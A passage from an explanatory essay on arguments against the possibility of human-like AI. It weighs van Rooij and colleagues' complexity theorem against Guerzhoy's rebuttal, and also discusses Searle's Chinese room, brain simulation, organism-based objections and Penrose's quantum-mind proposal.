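3. If the best program does clearly better than guessing, a perfect program must exist. If not, there probably isn't one.

Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, her method can't exist.

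*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this argument. The samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any process that a computer can run efficiently, so the proof works only if Dr. Ingenia's method can learn from all such processes. But she only needs it to work on human behaviour, which has a lot of structure. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for instance, and their sentences mostly follow grammar. The proof shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew. A problem that is hard in general can be easy in a particular case. Factoring 600-digit numbers is usually hard, but anyone can factor a 1 followed by 599 zeros.

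Guerzhoy adds that if the proof were sound, it would also show that no program can learn to sort the photographs in the ImageNet collection, although a neural network did so in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

The proof would be hard to repair, because that would require a mathematical description of human behaviour and a demonstration that it is hard to learn. People can do things that are impossible to learn to predict, such as encrypting a message with a secret random key, but other people can't predict the result either. Guerzhoy argues that the question remains open, and doesn't claim to have shown that human-like AI is possible.

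van Rooij and colleagues infer from their theorem that existing AI systems don't meet even its very low standard. This is hard to believe. AlphaGo's network, for example, predicted strong players' moves far better than chance. They would answer that this is one narrow task and that such successes can't extend to everything people do, but the theorem gives no reason why learning should work for Go and fail for ordinary life.

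Two members of the group, van Rooij and Guest, have since defended the theorem in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, an article that appeared in June 2026. Its preprint describes current AI systems as "decoys" that seem like human minds but that careful tests can expose. The preprint doesn't address Guerzhoy's objection, but it allows that AI may predict or imitate people on well-defined tasks. The theorem is only about imitating people, so it doesn't apply to a program such as AlphaZero.

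### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a locked room with a rule book in English and a supply of Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He doesn't know the language, but he follows the rules for matching one set of symbols to another and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle concluded from this that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

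A common reply is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man inside it doesn't, just as a brain can understand English even though no single neuron does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

The example relies on intuition about a person working through rules at an ordinary speed. If the rules were those of a modern language model, a single answer could take him about a million years. People have no experience of such a process, so their intuitions about it may not be reliable. That doesn't prove the system would understand anything, though.

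Searle's argument places no limit on behaviour, because it assumes that the room's answers are perfect. If the rule book were good enough, the room could also produce winning chess moves or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Searle could consistently say that nothing in it understood them. He died in September 2025, before the proofs of 2026, but they wouldn't have given him any reason to change his argument.

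### What exempts the brain?

Each neuron responds to electrical and chemical signals and, as far as anyone knows, follows the same physical laws as everything else. If a computer can imitate all these processes accurately enough, it can imitate the whole brain. Some sequence of mechanical steps could then do anything a person can, though people might not be able to build or run such a program in practice. This argument works only if a computer can calculate the relevant physics and small errors don't matter, and nobody has proved either.

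The assumption about errors requires less than it seems to. A simulation would probably soon diverge from the person it was based on, but it would only have to do something the person might have done. Turing made a similar point in 1950 about nervous systems, which work with continuous quantities. He described an analogue machine that calculates pi and is usually slightly off. A digital computer can't reproduce the machine's exact errors, but it can choose at random between values such as 3.13, 3.14 and 3.15 with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would find it hard to tell the two apart.

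Van Rooij and colleagues assume that the brain computes, and doubt only that engineers can find the right program. Searle thought that brains are machines, but that their understanding comes from their particular biology, and that a program can't produce understanding merely by imitating that biology. He pointed out that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. He may be right about understanding, but a simulated mathematician's proof would be a real proof, which anyone could check.

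Lucas accepted that engineers might create a mind from a very complicated arrangement of valves and relays. He said it would no longer be a machine "within the meaning of the act", because nobody could understand the whole from the operation of its parts. This makes his conclusion partly a matter of definition. This exception also doesn't fit digital computers, because a program follows its rules however large it gets.

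Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that living things differ from AI systems because they make and maintain themselves, which allows them to set their own goals. Roli and colleagues agree, and add that an AI system's actions don't come from the history of its own internal organisation. A reply on LessWrong, under *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, objects that a language model does have such a history, in its trained weights and the text it has processed so far.

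Unlike language models, organisms have to maintain themselves. A bacterium that doesn't find food will die, whereas a language model doesn't have to find its own electricity. This difference may explain why organisms need and want things, but it doesn't show that the chemistry inside a bacterium does anything a computer couldn't imitate. Roli and colleagues argue that no formal model will ever capture everything organisms might do. But a learning program is mechanical, and its programmer can't list in advance everything it will do either.

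Penrose proposed that some physical processes can't be computed and that the brain uses them. If he is right, the brain does something that no sequence of mechanical steps could do. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he suggested that this happens through quantum effects in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons. But no known physical theory requires such a process, and there is little evidence that neurons use one. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the quantum states would last no more than about 10⁻¹³ seconds, far too short to affect how neurons fire. Hameroff and others disputed his assumptions.

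People may also never manage to explain the mind in physical terms, even if it is entirely physical. *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism* (Herzog, Doerig and Sachse, 2023) argues that under certain conditions complexity could make such an explanation impossible in principle. That would limit what people can explain, not what physical or mechanical steps can do. Evolution produced brains without any explanation of how they work, and engineers train language models that they only partly understand.
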